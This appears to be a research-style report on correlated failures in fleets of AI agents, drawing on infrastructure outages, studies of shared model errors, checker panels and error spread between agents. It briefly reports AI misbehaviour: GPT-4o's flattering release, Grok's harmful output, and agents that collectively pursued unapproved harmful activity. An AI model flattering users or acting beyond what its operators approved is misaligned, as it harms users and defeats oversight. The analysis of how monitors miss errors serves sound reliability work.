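OpenAI promised to roll out changes more gradually, monitor the control planes as it does so, and give engineers an emergency way to reach an overloaded control plane. It also planned to let clusters run longer without a control plane and to deliberately release bad changes to check that its systems catch them.

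### CrowdStrike, July 2024

Even machines with different owners can fail together. CrowdStrike makes security software that runs deep inside Windows. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a faulty file that crashed about 8.5 million computers, according to a Microsoft estimate cited in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. These were less than 1 per cent of Windows machines, but they included many at hospitals and airlines.

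The flaw had been in the software since February. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) found that the program supplied 20 values to a component that could read 21. The tests and earlier files accepted anything in the 21st position, so the program never tried to read the missing value until the July file required it to check that position.

CrowdStrike released new program code in stages and let customers stay a version or two behind. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) shows that neither precaution covered its content files, which went to all customers at once. CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, but that didn't repair computers that had already crashed, and it took until 29 July to get about 99 per cent of its Windows installations back online. The company now releases content files in stages too, and customers can choose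 when to receive them.

| Outage | What was separate | What was shared | How fast it spread | What stopped it | How long that took |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, June 2025 | Service Control and its database in each region | Code and policy data | Seconds | Turning off the new check | 40 minutes, but up to 2 h 40 min in us-central1 |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Data centres in hundreds of cities | The feature file | Rapidly, with a new file every five minutes | Installing an old file | About 3 hours for core traffic, 5 h 38 min for everything |
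| AWS, October 2025 | Regions, and Enactors in three zones | One DNS record per service address | Immediately within the region | Restoring the record by hand | 2 h 37 min for DNS, 14.5 hours for everything |
| OpenAI, December 2024 | Hundreds of clusters | A monitoring service | 29 minutes | Reducing the load, then removing the service | 1 h 20 min for the first cluster, 4 h 22 min for the last |
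| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Millions of computers with different owners | Program code and a content file | Within 78 minutes | Withdrawing the file and repairing computers | 78 minutes to withdraw it, about 10 days for most repairs |

### What a fleet of agents shares

Agents in separate cells also share many parts, and a change to some of these parts reaches every agent much faster than a change to others. The figure for weights in this table comes from a case at OpenAI, and the others are estimates based on how such systems usually work.

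| Shared part | When an instance gets a change | Time to reach the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | At its next call after the provider switches versions | A day or two |
| System instructions | At its next model call or its next session | Minutes to hours |
| Tool descriptions | When it next loads its list of tools | Minutes, or days for long-running instances |
| Filters | At the next message or action they check | Seconds to minutes |
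| Common memory | At its next lookup | Seconds |
| The provider's service | At its next call | Almost none |

#### Weights

An update to a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can give every instance the same new flaw. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged their doubts and anger. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

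OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts that the release began on a Thursday and finished on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's instructions that night to reduce the harm quickly, then spent about 24 hours from Monday restoring the old weights. Replacing weights is slow, which gives people time to notice a bad update but also prolongs the repair.

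An operator can often request a fixed version of a model instead of the newest one. The fleet's model then changes only when the operator chooses, until the provider retires that version.

#### System instructions

*System instructions* are the standing text that an agent receives before its task. They can be edited quickly, which helps in an emergency, but a mistake in them spreads just as quickly. In July 2025, an update to the code behind Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, accidentally restored discarded instructions. The update was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Like Google's unused code, the old instructions did no harm until another change activated them.

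A bad instruction can also affect several models at once. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic instructed Claude Code to keep its text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Weeks of internal testing had shown no problem. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that this instruction, combined with other instruction changes, made the agent worse at programming on three models. Broader tests later found a 3 per cent drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction after four days. An operator who had divided a fleet among those three models would have had the problem throughout the fleet.

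A drop like this is much harder to notice than a crash. Anthropic had made two other harmful changes in the preceding weeks. One lowered the default amount of reasoning, and the other had a bug that made the agent repeatedly lose its earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for an hour. Each change affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like ordinary variation. Finding the bug alone took Anthropic more than a week.

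#### Tool descriptions

An agent learns what a tool does from a short description, which usually lists the inputs and their units. If an outside company runs the tool, it may be able to change the description without telling the operator. Suppose a new description wrongly says that a refund tool takes amounts in pence, when it takes pounds. An agent refunding £20 will enter 2,000, and the customer will get £2,000. Every instance that loads the new description will make the same mistake, whatever cell it is in.

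Instances that started earlier may keep the old description until they finish. Some refunds would then go right and others go wrong with no obvious pattern, as with Cloudflare's alternating files. Recording which version of each description an instance used would make the cause much easier to find. The operator could also store an approved copy and load new versions only after checking them.

#### Filters

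In many fleets, the agents share a filter, such as a monitor that reviews proposed actions. Operators want to update it quickly, for the same reason Cloudflare rebuilt its bot file every five minutes. A bad update could stop all the agents if the filter rejects everything, or leave them all unprotected if it accepts everything.

Google decided after its outage that Service Control should let requests through when a check fails. This is sensible for a quota check, where the worst result is probably some unpaid usage, but it would be a poor rule for a filter between an agent and a customer's database. Cloudflare's practice of keeping the last working version suits agents better. If there is no working version, the operator could let agents continue to read data but suspend payments and deletions.

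#### Common memory

Some agents save notes for later tasks, and a fleet may keep these notes in one store. Like Google's policy database, the store can deliver a bad entry to every region within seconds. For example, an instance might misread one email and note that a supplier no longer requires order numbers. Any other instance that looks up the supplier will find that note.

Each note is in effect a small configuration change, and an agent may write hundreds a day that nobody reviews. If the cells need each other's notes and so can't have separate memories, the operator can delay new notes for a few hours and release them to one cell at a time.

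#### The provider's service

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic reported higher error rates on Fable, Mythos, Opus, Sonnet, Haiku and other models at the same time, so switching from one Claude model to another would have been an unreliable remedy. Anthropic found the cause in eight minutes and applied a fix ten minutes later, but the incident lasted 1 hour and 18 minutes, according to IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026).

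Another provider would probably have helped that day, but might not have on 3 September. Failures at Anthropic and at xAI, which makes Grok, began at about 13:30 UTC, and OpenAI's began shortly before 15:00. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reports no evidence of a common cause, so the overlap may have been chance. An operator whose agents all switched from Anthropic to OpenAI at 14:00 would have hit OpenAI's outage within about an hour.

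Failures across a provider's whole service may be unusual. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) studied 156 serious incidents in Microsoft's systems for running AI models between April and June 2025. About 96 per cent affected only one endpoint, the address through which programs reach a particular model. However, the incidents came from the middle of Microsoft's severity scale, and the widest outages would probably rank higher. Even an incident limited to one endpoint can stop a thousand agents in ten cells if they all send their calls to that endpoint.

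## How often agents that share a model fail together

A provider's outage stops every agent at once, but the effect of a flaw in the model is harder to predict. A thousand instances with the same flaw might fail one at a time over several months or all on the same afternoon, depending on how closely their errors are correlated. Researchers have begun to measure that correlation, mostly with exam-style questions.

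### Errors that don't cancel

Suppose an insurer's agents each set the payout on one claim, and a typical payout is £100 too high or too low. Independent errors would mostly cancel across the fleet, but agents that share a model have some error in common, and that part does not cancel.

Let σ² be the variance of one agent's error (its average square, here 100² = 10,000) and *N* the number of agents. Let ρ be the correlation between any two agents' errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Then:

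variance of the average error = (1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ²

Each agent's error has an individual part and a common part. The individual parts partly cancel when averaged, so the first term shrinks as the fleet grows. The common part is the same for every agent, so averaging leaves it unchanged and the second term does not shrink, however many agents are added.

| Agents | Typical error of the average payout, independent | Same, with a correlation of 0.2 |
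|---|---|---|
| 1 | £100 | £100 |
| 10 | £32 | £53 |
| 100 | £10 | £46 |
| 10,000 | £1 | £45 |

Over 10,000 claims, the insurer's total would typically be wrong by about £10,000 if the errors were independent and £447,000 if they had a correlation of 0.2, which would be barely visible in a chart of two agents' errors. The formula also implies that *N* correlated agents are equivalent to only *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent ones, which at a correlation of 0.2 never exceeds five, however many agents there are.

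### The worst month

Averages describe outages poorly, because ten small failures at once do more damage than ten spread over ten months. Nuclear safety engineers have a similar problem with backup pumps, which are useless if they all fail in the same emergency. Their *beta-factor model* assumes that a fraction β of each part's failures comes from common causes that disable every part at once, and that the rest affect each part separately.

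Suppose a fleet has 20 cells, each cell has a 1 per cent chance of failing in any month, and a tenth of those failures have a cause that makes every cell fail. The chance of a common-cause failure is then 0.1 × 1% = 0.1% a month, so all 20 cells fail together about once in 1,000 months. If every failure were independent, the chance of all 20 failing in the same month would be 0.01²⁰, or one in 10⁴⁰.

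The average loss in both cases is 20 × 1% = 0.2 cells a month. The table adds an undivided system that also fails in 1 per cent of months.

| Arrangement | Average share of work lost | Everything fails together | Loss to expect once in 1,000 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cells, independent failures | 1% | Practically never | 3 cells or more |
| 20 cells, a tenth from common causes | 1% | Once in 1,000 months | All 20 cells |
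| One undivided system | 1% | Once in 100 months | Everything |

As with AWS's ten cells, isolation changes the size of the worst event but not the average. In this example it makes total failure ten times rarer. Adding more cells would not help further, because a common cause disables 40 cells as easily as 20. To make total failure rarer still, the operator would have to reduce β.

For a fleet of agents, β depends largely on how often a trigger reaches all the cells. Sharing a model doesn't make β equal to 1, because a trigger in one customer's email reaches only one cell.

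The only way to know how often all the cells fail together is to count those events. The correlation between pairs of cells is not a reliable estimate of β, even though both are about 0.1 in this example. Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often three or more parts all fail. Suppose every fault disabled three cells chosen at random. Each cell could still fail in 1 per cent of months, and any two would still have a correlation of about 0.1, but all 20 would almost never fail together.

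### Programs written separately

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether programs written separately for the same task fail independently. Engineers had hoped to avoid shared flaws by having separate teams write such programs and letting the versions vote. Twenty-seven students at two universities, who had no contact with one another, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program passed 200 tests. On a million further inputs, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A few kinds of mistake, mostly in difficult geometry, caused most of these shared failures.

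In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed the same 200 tests, and 27 of those programs made no errors on the million inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

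The program has to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Most of the faulty versions had the same bug. They calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which for a long, flat triangle is much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Of 158 pairs of faulty programs from different agents, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

Majority voting still reduced failures. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a voting group of three failed 131 times. The worst program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group failed 419 times. A vote removes a mistake that only one program makes, but if two of the three make the circle mistake, they outvote the correct one.

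Ron and colleagues also traced some failures to an ambiguous passage about angles in the specification. Ambiguous instructions can cause the same problem for agents. If "refund the order" could mean with or without the delivery charge, two different models may both choose the wrong reading, and replacing one of them won't make the instruction clearer.

### Copies of one model

Copies of a model can give different answers to the same question because the model chooses each word partly at random. Asking again therefore corrects some errors, but not most. Chen compared repeated answers from one model with answers from six different models of similar accuracy. Errors had a correlation of 0.80 in the repeated answers and 0.42 across the different models. At 0.80, a million copies would be equivalent to only 1.25 independent ones.

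In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) prove a related result about training several predictors on the same data. Retraining with fresh randomness can remove errors that come from chance in the training process. But if the data contained no examples of a certain kind of case, all the predictors may get that case wrong, and only more data will help. Instances of one agent all come from a single training run, so they also share the errors that came from chance.

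Instances usually work on different tasks, though, and there is less evidence about that case. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that a model tends to get right or wrong together. Ali detected none when the model answered each question independently, but groups appeared when all the questions in one pass shared a random seed (the number that determines the model's random choices) or a prompt with the same worked examples.

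This is mildly reassuring about chance errors, but it is weak evidence about lasting flaws. A model that always misreads a certain kind of invoice makes the same error in every run, so the error would not show up as a correlation between runs. A fleet also resembles the less favourable condition in Ali's test, because its instances share their system instructions.

How many agents a lasting flaw affects at once depends on how much their tasks have in common. Suppose the model mishandles one task in 1,000, and 1,000 instances each take on an unrelated task. On average one instance fails, and the chance that five or more fail is only about 0.4 per cent. If they all have to read the same badly formatted price list, and its formatting triggers the flaw, all 1,000 may fail, even though the model and its error rate could be the same in both cases.

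#### Copies told to differ

Instances of a model can also give the same answer when told to differ. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked people and 16 language models to answer open questions, such as naming any city. Some had to match the answer of a partner they couldn't communicate with, and others had to give a different one. When trying to match, two copies of a model agreed 72 per cent of the time and two people 31 per cent. When trying to differ, the copies still agreed 27 per cent of the time and the people 4 per cent.

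The models often wrote down the right strategy, to choose something obscure, but copies that reason alike may well choose the same obscure city. They did better when they listed many valid answers and then picked one at random. More randomness in their wording and pairing different models also helped. Operators should therefore be careful with instructions such as "choose a quiet time for the backup". A thousand instances might all choose 3:17 a.m., whereas ordinary code with a random number generator would spread the backups out.

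#### Copies that read the same commentary

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) studied the effects of this similarity in a simulated market for one asset. Copies of one model traded alongside traders who bought and sold at random. The asset's true value rose from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90, and the researchers measured how far the market price differed from it.

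With good information, adding more agents made the market more stable and kept the price closer to the true value, because they all recognised the same mispricing and traded to correct it. The researchers then gave every agent the same false commentary in every round, telling them that the displayed estimate of the asset's value was 25 to 30 per cent too high and that they should trade on a lower figure. In markets made up entirely of agents, the price error reached five to seven times that of a market with only random traders. The share of trades that moved the price in the right direction fell from 100 per cent with harmless commentary to between 42 and 68 per cent with the false commentary, depending on the model.

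The experiment illustrates how much damage a common trigger can do, but not how much of that damage came from sharing a model, because Ross and colleagues did not test copies reading different commentary or different models trading together. People who believed the same false report might also have sold together. The experiment used a single simplified market with three to five runs per condition, and newer models have replaced the ones tested.

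### How much different models add

If copies are this similar, an operator might put a second model in some cells. Whether that would help depends on how often different models make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) analysed two public collections of test results. In one, 71 models had answered about 14,000 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. In the other, which covered 349 models and questions that mostly had ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Two models from the same company agreed 2 to 7 percentage points more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies.

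Some of this agreement arises because certain wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. These shared mistakes can still make a majority vote wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of questions, but the vote often didn't select that answer.

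Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to pick the best quarter of applicants for interview. About 20 per cent of the applicants got no interviews. If the firms had each picked a quarter independently at random, 0.3 per cent (0.75²⁰) would have got none. Some of the applicants with no interviews were presumably a poor fit for the job, so the gap is partly due to models agreeing on the right answer.

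#### Capability and similarity

Agreement is hard to interpret when models are accurate, because two good models agree on most questions simply by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore developed a measure, CAPA, that subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

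For example, two models that are each 90 per cent accurate on four-option questions would agree on about 81 per cent of them if their errors were independent. If they agree on 91 per cent, CAPA is about 0.5. CAPA counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and, where available, uses the probability each model gives to each option. By this measure, too, more capable models made more similar mistakes.

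Ross and colleagues found the same pattern in trading decisions. Before running the market, they gave seven models 64 scenarios with different prices, trends and analyst opinions. They removed the part of each model's decision that responded to the gap between price and value, then correlated the remainders for all 21 pairs. The correlation rose with the models' general capability, which explained about half the variation between pairs. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference.

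The common part of the models' behaviour had a variance of 0.010, compared with 0.021 for a single model. By the formula for averages, adding more models like these could remove at most about half the variance. That probably overstates how alike single decisions are, because the researchers averaged five responses per scenario, which removes much of the randomness. The remaining variance may also include sensible reactions to trends or analysts, so it may not all be error. The finding about companies is also weak, because no company supplied more than two of the models, so at most three of the 21 pairs came from the same company.

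Better models can make more similar mistakes and still fail together less often, because they make fewer mistakes overall. Suppose two models are each wrong on 10 per cent of tasks and their errors have a correlation of 0.4. They are both wrong on 4.6 per cent of tasks. If newer versions are each wrong on only 2 per cent of tasks but their errors have a correlation of 0.7, they are both wrong on 1.4 per cent. The newer pair fails together less often, but when one model fails, the other is less likely to get the task right.

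#### When every model fails

Chen counted the problems that every model in a pool failed. All 67 models, from 21 providers, gave wrong answers to 17 of 330 open-ended mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of AI models predicted only 2.3 per cent. In a separate pool, all 18 models failed five of 63 hard programming problems. The counts are small, and a mistake in an answer key would also count as a failure by every model.

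How often all the models failed together depended heavily on the question format. On each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models answered correctly. When Chen removed the options from 79 such questions, every model failed on the same ten. With only a few options, some model in a large pool will usually guess correctly. Agents rarely get a list of options, so multiple-choice tests probably understate how often they would all fail.

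Other measures, such as error correlation, can exaggerate how often models fail together. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared three older models' forecasts on 568 yes-or-no questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. But each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models, so two forecasters who always said 50 per cent would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular misconception.

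#### Choosing models that differ

Company names are a poor guide to how much models differ, so Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to measure the differences directly. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compared them using a file-compression program. Compressing two texts together saves more space than compressing them separately if the texts have similar patterns. The researchers then removed the effects of length and of how often each character appeared.

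Models whose texts differed more by this measure shared fewer wrong answers on all ten tests in the study. The average correlation across 703 pairs was a modest −0.216 after controlling for capability and similarity of meaning, and about half that with a stronger measure of meaning. Groups of five models chosen for their differences gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, about a tenth fewer than the 12.7 from equally capable groups. Choosing them required only samples of text that an operator could collect cheaply.

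The most useful figure for containing failures is the probability that a second model also fails a task the first has failed. If both models have an error rate of *p*, that probability is *p* + ρ(1 − *p*), where ρ is the correlation between their errors. With an error rate of 10 per cent and Chen's correlations, a copy of the first model would fail 82 per cent of these tasks, a different model 48 per cent, and a model with independent errors 10 per cent. A different model might therefore complete about half of the tasks the first failed, provided that the operator could tell which answers were wrong.

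This estimate comes from questions that are hard for every model. It may be too pessimistic for a defect that one company introduces in an update, such as the flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o, and too optimistic for an ambiguous instruction that every model receives.

### Checkers that share a model

Many operators have one model check another's work, although a checker built on the agent's own model may share its blind spots.

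Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that two checkers both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, it is:

P(both accept) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The table assumes that each checker accepts 10 per cent of false claims. Gorbett and colleagues measured the average correlations of 0.26 and 0.36, and the 0.80 is Chen's figure for repeated answers from one model.

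| Pair of checkers | Correlation | False claims that both accept |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 1.0% |
| Models from different families | 0.26 | 3.3% |
| Models from the same family | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| Copies of one model | 0.80 | 8.2% |

A checker's accuracy can matter more than its model family. If the second checker came from the same family as the first but accepted only 5 per cent of false claims, 2.9 per cent of false claims would get past both checkers, fewer than with the pair from different families.

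Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models by reading their judgements from their internal activity. With one method of reading it, both models in a pair accepted the same false claim 9.8 per cent of the time when they came from the same family and 8.9 per cent when they came from different families. With another method, the figures were 8.4 and 8.9 per cent, so mixing families gave no advantage.

They also propose a test that an operator can run without knowing the right answers. The operator asks each checker separately about two opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A checker that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. Across the models' written answers, up to 37 per cent of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and this test alone could prove that at least 11 per cent were false. The test can't detect a checker that confidently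 accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, as a checker with a consistent misunderstanding would.

#### Panels of checkers

Adding checkers helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges (9/(1 + 8 × 0.39)).

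All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, that would have been expected on fewer than one. When they were unanimous, they were right 91 per cent of the time. The panel scored 72.0 per cent and its best member 71.8 per cent. Some of the sentences were ambiguous, and "right" meant agreeing with the majority of 100 people, so the models may do better on clear-cut questions. Even so, a company that requires nine models to approve a large payment shouldn't expect nine independent checks.

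Checkers can also favour work that resembles their own. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the answers of 39 others without an answer key. Each of the nine gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to its own, even after allowing for accuracy. One of them, a large Qwen model, marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 per cent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored 51 per cent on a multiple-choice version of the test and the small Qwen model 41 per cent.

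#### Measuring a checker's blind spots

Operators often test a checker by planting errors and counting how many it catches. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, suggests comparing this with how it performs on the agent's own errors:

coincident-failure ratio = share of the agent's own errors that the checker misses / share of planted errors that it misses

A ratio of 1 means the checker misses the agent's errors no more often than errors from other sources. Suppose a fleet takes a million actions, 2 per cent of them are wrong, and the checker misses 10 per cent of planted errors. The operator expects 2,000 wrong actions to get through. If the checker misses 30 per cent of the agent's own errors, the ratio is 3 and 6,000 get through.

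Calculating the ratio requires finding the errors that both the agent and the checker missed, for instance by having people examine a random sample of approved actions. The ratio needs to be measured again whenever either model changes. Ghanem says nobody has yet tested directly whether models that write, defend and attack the same software fail together across all three roles.

Ordinary code can be a more independent checker, though only for rules that somebody can state exactly. A program that compares each refund with the price of the order will catch a refund of £2,000 on a £20 purchase, whichever model proposed it. It won't detect that a customer's sad story is invented, so the operator still needs a model or a person to judge that.

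### What is missing for long tasks

Most of these studies examine single answers. An agent on a long task may take hundreds of steps, see the results and change course. There seems to be no good measurement of how often copies of one model fail together on such tasks, and the rate could plausibly be higher or lower than on exam questions.

Small random differences early in a task can lead two copies down different paths, so that only one of them triggers a shared flaw. But a long task gives each copy many chances to trigger it. If the chance is 1 per cent at each step, about 63 per cent of copies will have triggered the flaw within 100 steps. Because they would do so at different times, a breaker that counts failures across a cell might act before most of them were affected.

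The closest evidence is incomplete. Ron and colleagues used agents that worked through a whole programming task, but compared only the finished programs. Tieman and Markou leave agents that use tools to future work. They also point to the Hugging Face incident that Hochstein discussed, in which hundreds of agents worked together on harmful activity that no operator had approved, and few refused. That looks like a shared failure on a long task, but the agents were messaging each other, so the behaviour may have spread between them instead of arising separately in each one.

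A better experiment would run several hundred copies of a current model on realistic tasks and plant a trigger in a file they all read. Researchers could then record how many copies fail, how severely and how far apart in time. Repeating the test with half the copies replaced by another model would show how much a mixed fleet helps.

An operator can't get the same information by waiting. After two years without a total failure, a fleet's monthly risk of one could still be as high as 12 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Confirming a risk of 0.1 per cent, as in the example with 20 cells, would take about 250 years of records.

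## Errors that pass from one agent to another

Agents that share a flaw can fail at the same time without any contact. Agents that work together can also pick up errors from one another, so one agent's mistake may end up in the work of hundreds.

### Four channels

An error in a *message* reaches only the agents that receive the message. If they use it for one task and then stop, the error may not spread further.

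An error in *shared memory* can mislead other instances weeks after the one that wrote it has finished. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, warns that corrupt entries can spread faster than checks on individual agents can contain them, because every agent trusts the store. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is about contamination between users that happens without an attacker. For example, an agent might note that "the customer" wants prices without tax, without recording which customer, and other instances might then leave the tax off for everyone.

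An error in *shared files or code* can affect agents that never read it. If a coding agent breaks a function that converts currencies, every agent that calls the function gets wrong prices.

One agent's output may also be another's instructions, as when a planning agent writes tasks for a group of workers. A worker may check a doubtful fact, but it will often carry out a doubtful instruction without questioning it.

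### One false statement in a chain of agents

Suppose a supplier emails an online shop to say that it will take back faulty goods within 60 days.

| Step | What happens | What could catch the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A reading agent summarises the email but leaves out the word "faulty" | Comparing the summary with the email |
| 2 | The agent saves its summary in shared memory | Requiring every note to quote its source |
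| 3 | A planning agent finds the note and tells 50 refund agents to accept any return within 60 days | Having the planner open the email as well as the note |
| 4 | The refund agents approve returns of goods that work perfectly | An alarm on a sudden rise in approvals |
| 5 | A coding agent puts the new policy on the shop's website | A person's approval for changes to public policies |
| 6 | The supplier refuses the goods | Nothing, because the shop has already paid the refunds |

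After step 1, changing one sentence would correct the error. After step 5, the shop has to correct the note, the planner's instructions and the website, and it may have to honour the refunds it promised. The website also makes the error harder to detect, because an agent that doubts the note may check it against the website and find that they agree. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which agents had produced about four times as much work based on an error by the sixth step of a project as by the second.

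A checker at step 4 that reads only the note will approve every refund, no matter how capable its model is, because it needs the email to find the error.

### When an error spreads

Whether an error spreads or dies out depends on a simple product:

new errors per error = agents that read each output × chance that each accepts and repeats the error

If five agents read each output and each has a 30 per cent chance of accepting an error in it, the error passes from one agent to 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 others on average. Those pass it to 2.25 more, and after ten steps about 170 agents in a very large fleet have accepted it. A check that halves the chance of acceptance lowers the average from 1.5 to 0.75. This is below 1, the threshold epidemiologists also use to judge whether a disease will spread, so the error dies out after reaching about four agents on average, counting the first.

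These are averages, so even at 1.5, about a third of errors would die out by chance. An operator might therefore see several harmless errors before one that keeps spreading.

When each affected agent passes an error to more than one other agent on average, a cell boundary limits the damage. If each output goes to five random agents in a fleet of 1,000, an error that takes hold eventually reaches about 580 of them. If outputs never leave a cell of 100, the error reaches about 58 agents, and at most 100.

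An error can spread through the whole fleet if each affected cell passes it to more than one other cell on average. Suppose one in ten of those 58 instances sends an output to an agent in another cell, and each output has a 30 per cent chance of being accepted. The error then enters an average of 58 × 0.1 × 0.3 ≈ 1.7 other cells, so it can keep spreading. If only one in 50 instances sends such an output, the average falls to about 0.35 and the error usually stops after a cell or two. Larger cells have more instances that can pass on an error, so they need tighter limits on what leaves the cell.

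#### Readers that share a model

The calculation assumes that each reader decides independently. In a fleet with several models, some readers might reject a false statement that others accept, which would slow its spread. If all the readers run the same model, they are about equally likely to accept a given statement. An average acceptance rate of 30 per cent could then mean that all the readers accept the same three false statements in ten and reject the other seven.

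Each of the three accepted statements would then produce five new errors, not 1.5. A check that caught half of all false statements would lower the average to 0.75, apparently below the threshold, but each statement it missed would still produce five new errors. An operator should therefore measure acceptance separately for different kinds of statement.

#### Measured acceptance

Acceptance can be much higher than 30 per cent. Xie and colleagues tested six popular agent frameworks by planting an outdated notice about a data source in the first agent's instructions. In five of them, every agent ended up relying on the notice, even though some of the systems included reviewers. They then fitted a model of the spread to four layouts and estimated that an error had a 37 to 92 per cent chance of crossing a single link. Agents that had accepted the error almost never dropped it. The notice was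 plausible, and the agents probably had nothing that contradicted it, so more obvious errors would presumably spread less.

Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, linked six copies of grok-4.3 so that each could send to two, four or five others, and planted a false report in one copy. On average, 0.67, 1.33 and 1.67 of that copy's immediate readers accepted the report. This was a third of the readers in every layout, so only the number of readers made the difference. However, the researchers had given every source a reliability score, and the model always followed the source with the higher score. The experiment confirms that an error spreads to more agents when more of them read it, but it doesn't show how readily agents accept errors in ordinary work.

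Adding readers doesn't always increase the spread. Niu and colleagues prove that if an agent divides a fixed amount of communication among its readers, the number of readers doesn't change the threshold, because each added reader leaves less for the others. This might describe an agent with a limit on messages, but not shared memory, where a note takes the same effort to write however many agents read it.

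### Experiments with planted faults

Engineers have long tested conventional systems by *fault injection*, deliberately causing faults and recording what happens. In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) applied this method to groups of agents. They injected 15 kinds of fault into three systems, each running on GPT-5 and on DeepSeek-V3, and measured how many tasks each system could still solve out of those it normally solved.

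Two of the systems, MetaGPT and Table-Critic, have very different layouts. MetaGPT's agents write software in sequence, each working on the previous one's output. Table-Critic answers questions about tables, and a judge sends doubtful answers back for correction.

| Fault | MetaGPT: tasks still solved | Table-Critic: tasks still solved |
|---|---|---|
| A plan that can't be carried out | 44–56% | Over 89% |
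| Confused roles | 24–32% | 79–91% |
| Contradictory or vague instructions | At most 14% | 17–41% |
| An instruction to trust another agent without checking | 0% | 6% with GPT-5, 71% with DeepSeek-V3 |

The loop did better in every row, although the systems had different tasks, so the layout may not explain the whole difference.

The last row shows the danger of using one agent's output as another's instructions. Jia and colleagues told Table-Critic's judge to trust the agent whose answers it was judging, then put errors into those answers. GPT-5, the stronger model, approved nearly all of the errors, while DeepSeek-V3 often ignored the instruction and corrected the answers. Newer models have replaced both, but an operator can't assume that a better model will be more likely to reject a bad instruction.

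MetaGPT still solved over 93 per cent of its usual tasks when the researchers duplicated messages, sent them in circles or delivered them to the wrong agents, because ordinary code filters out such messages before an agent reads them. That code could not filter out a well-formed message that contained a false statement.

#### A second path for information

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, examined 15,882 faults in communication between agents, such as lost, late, incomplete or altered messages. They compared three layouts on 100 tasks. In the sequential layout, a worker's evidence passed through a verifier to the agent that made the decision. In the hierarchical layout, a supervisor received the evidence directly, but still by only one route. The flat layout added a second route from the worker to the decision-maker. It completed 53 per cent of tasks despite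 the faults, while the other two completed about 3 per cent.

The gap is partly due to strict scoring, under which a correct answer could count as a failure if the required evidence was missing. The second route also helped only with faults that occurred after the worker found the evidence. For earlier faults, the success rates differed by less than one percentage point. Two routes protect against damage on the way to the decision-maker, but a worker that is already wrong sends the same error along both.

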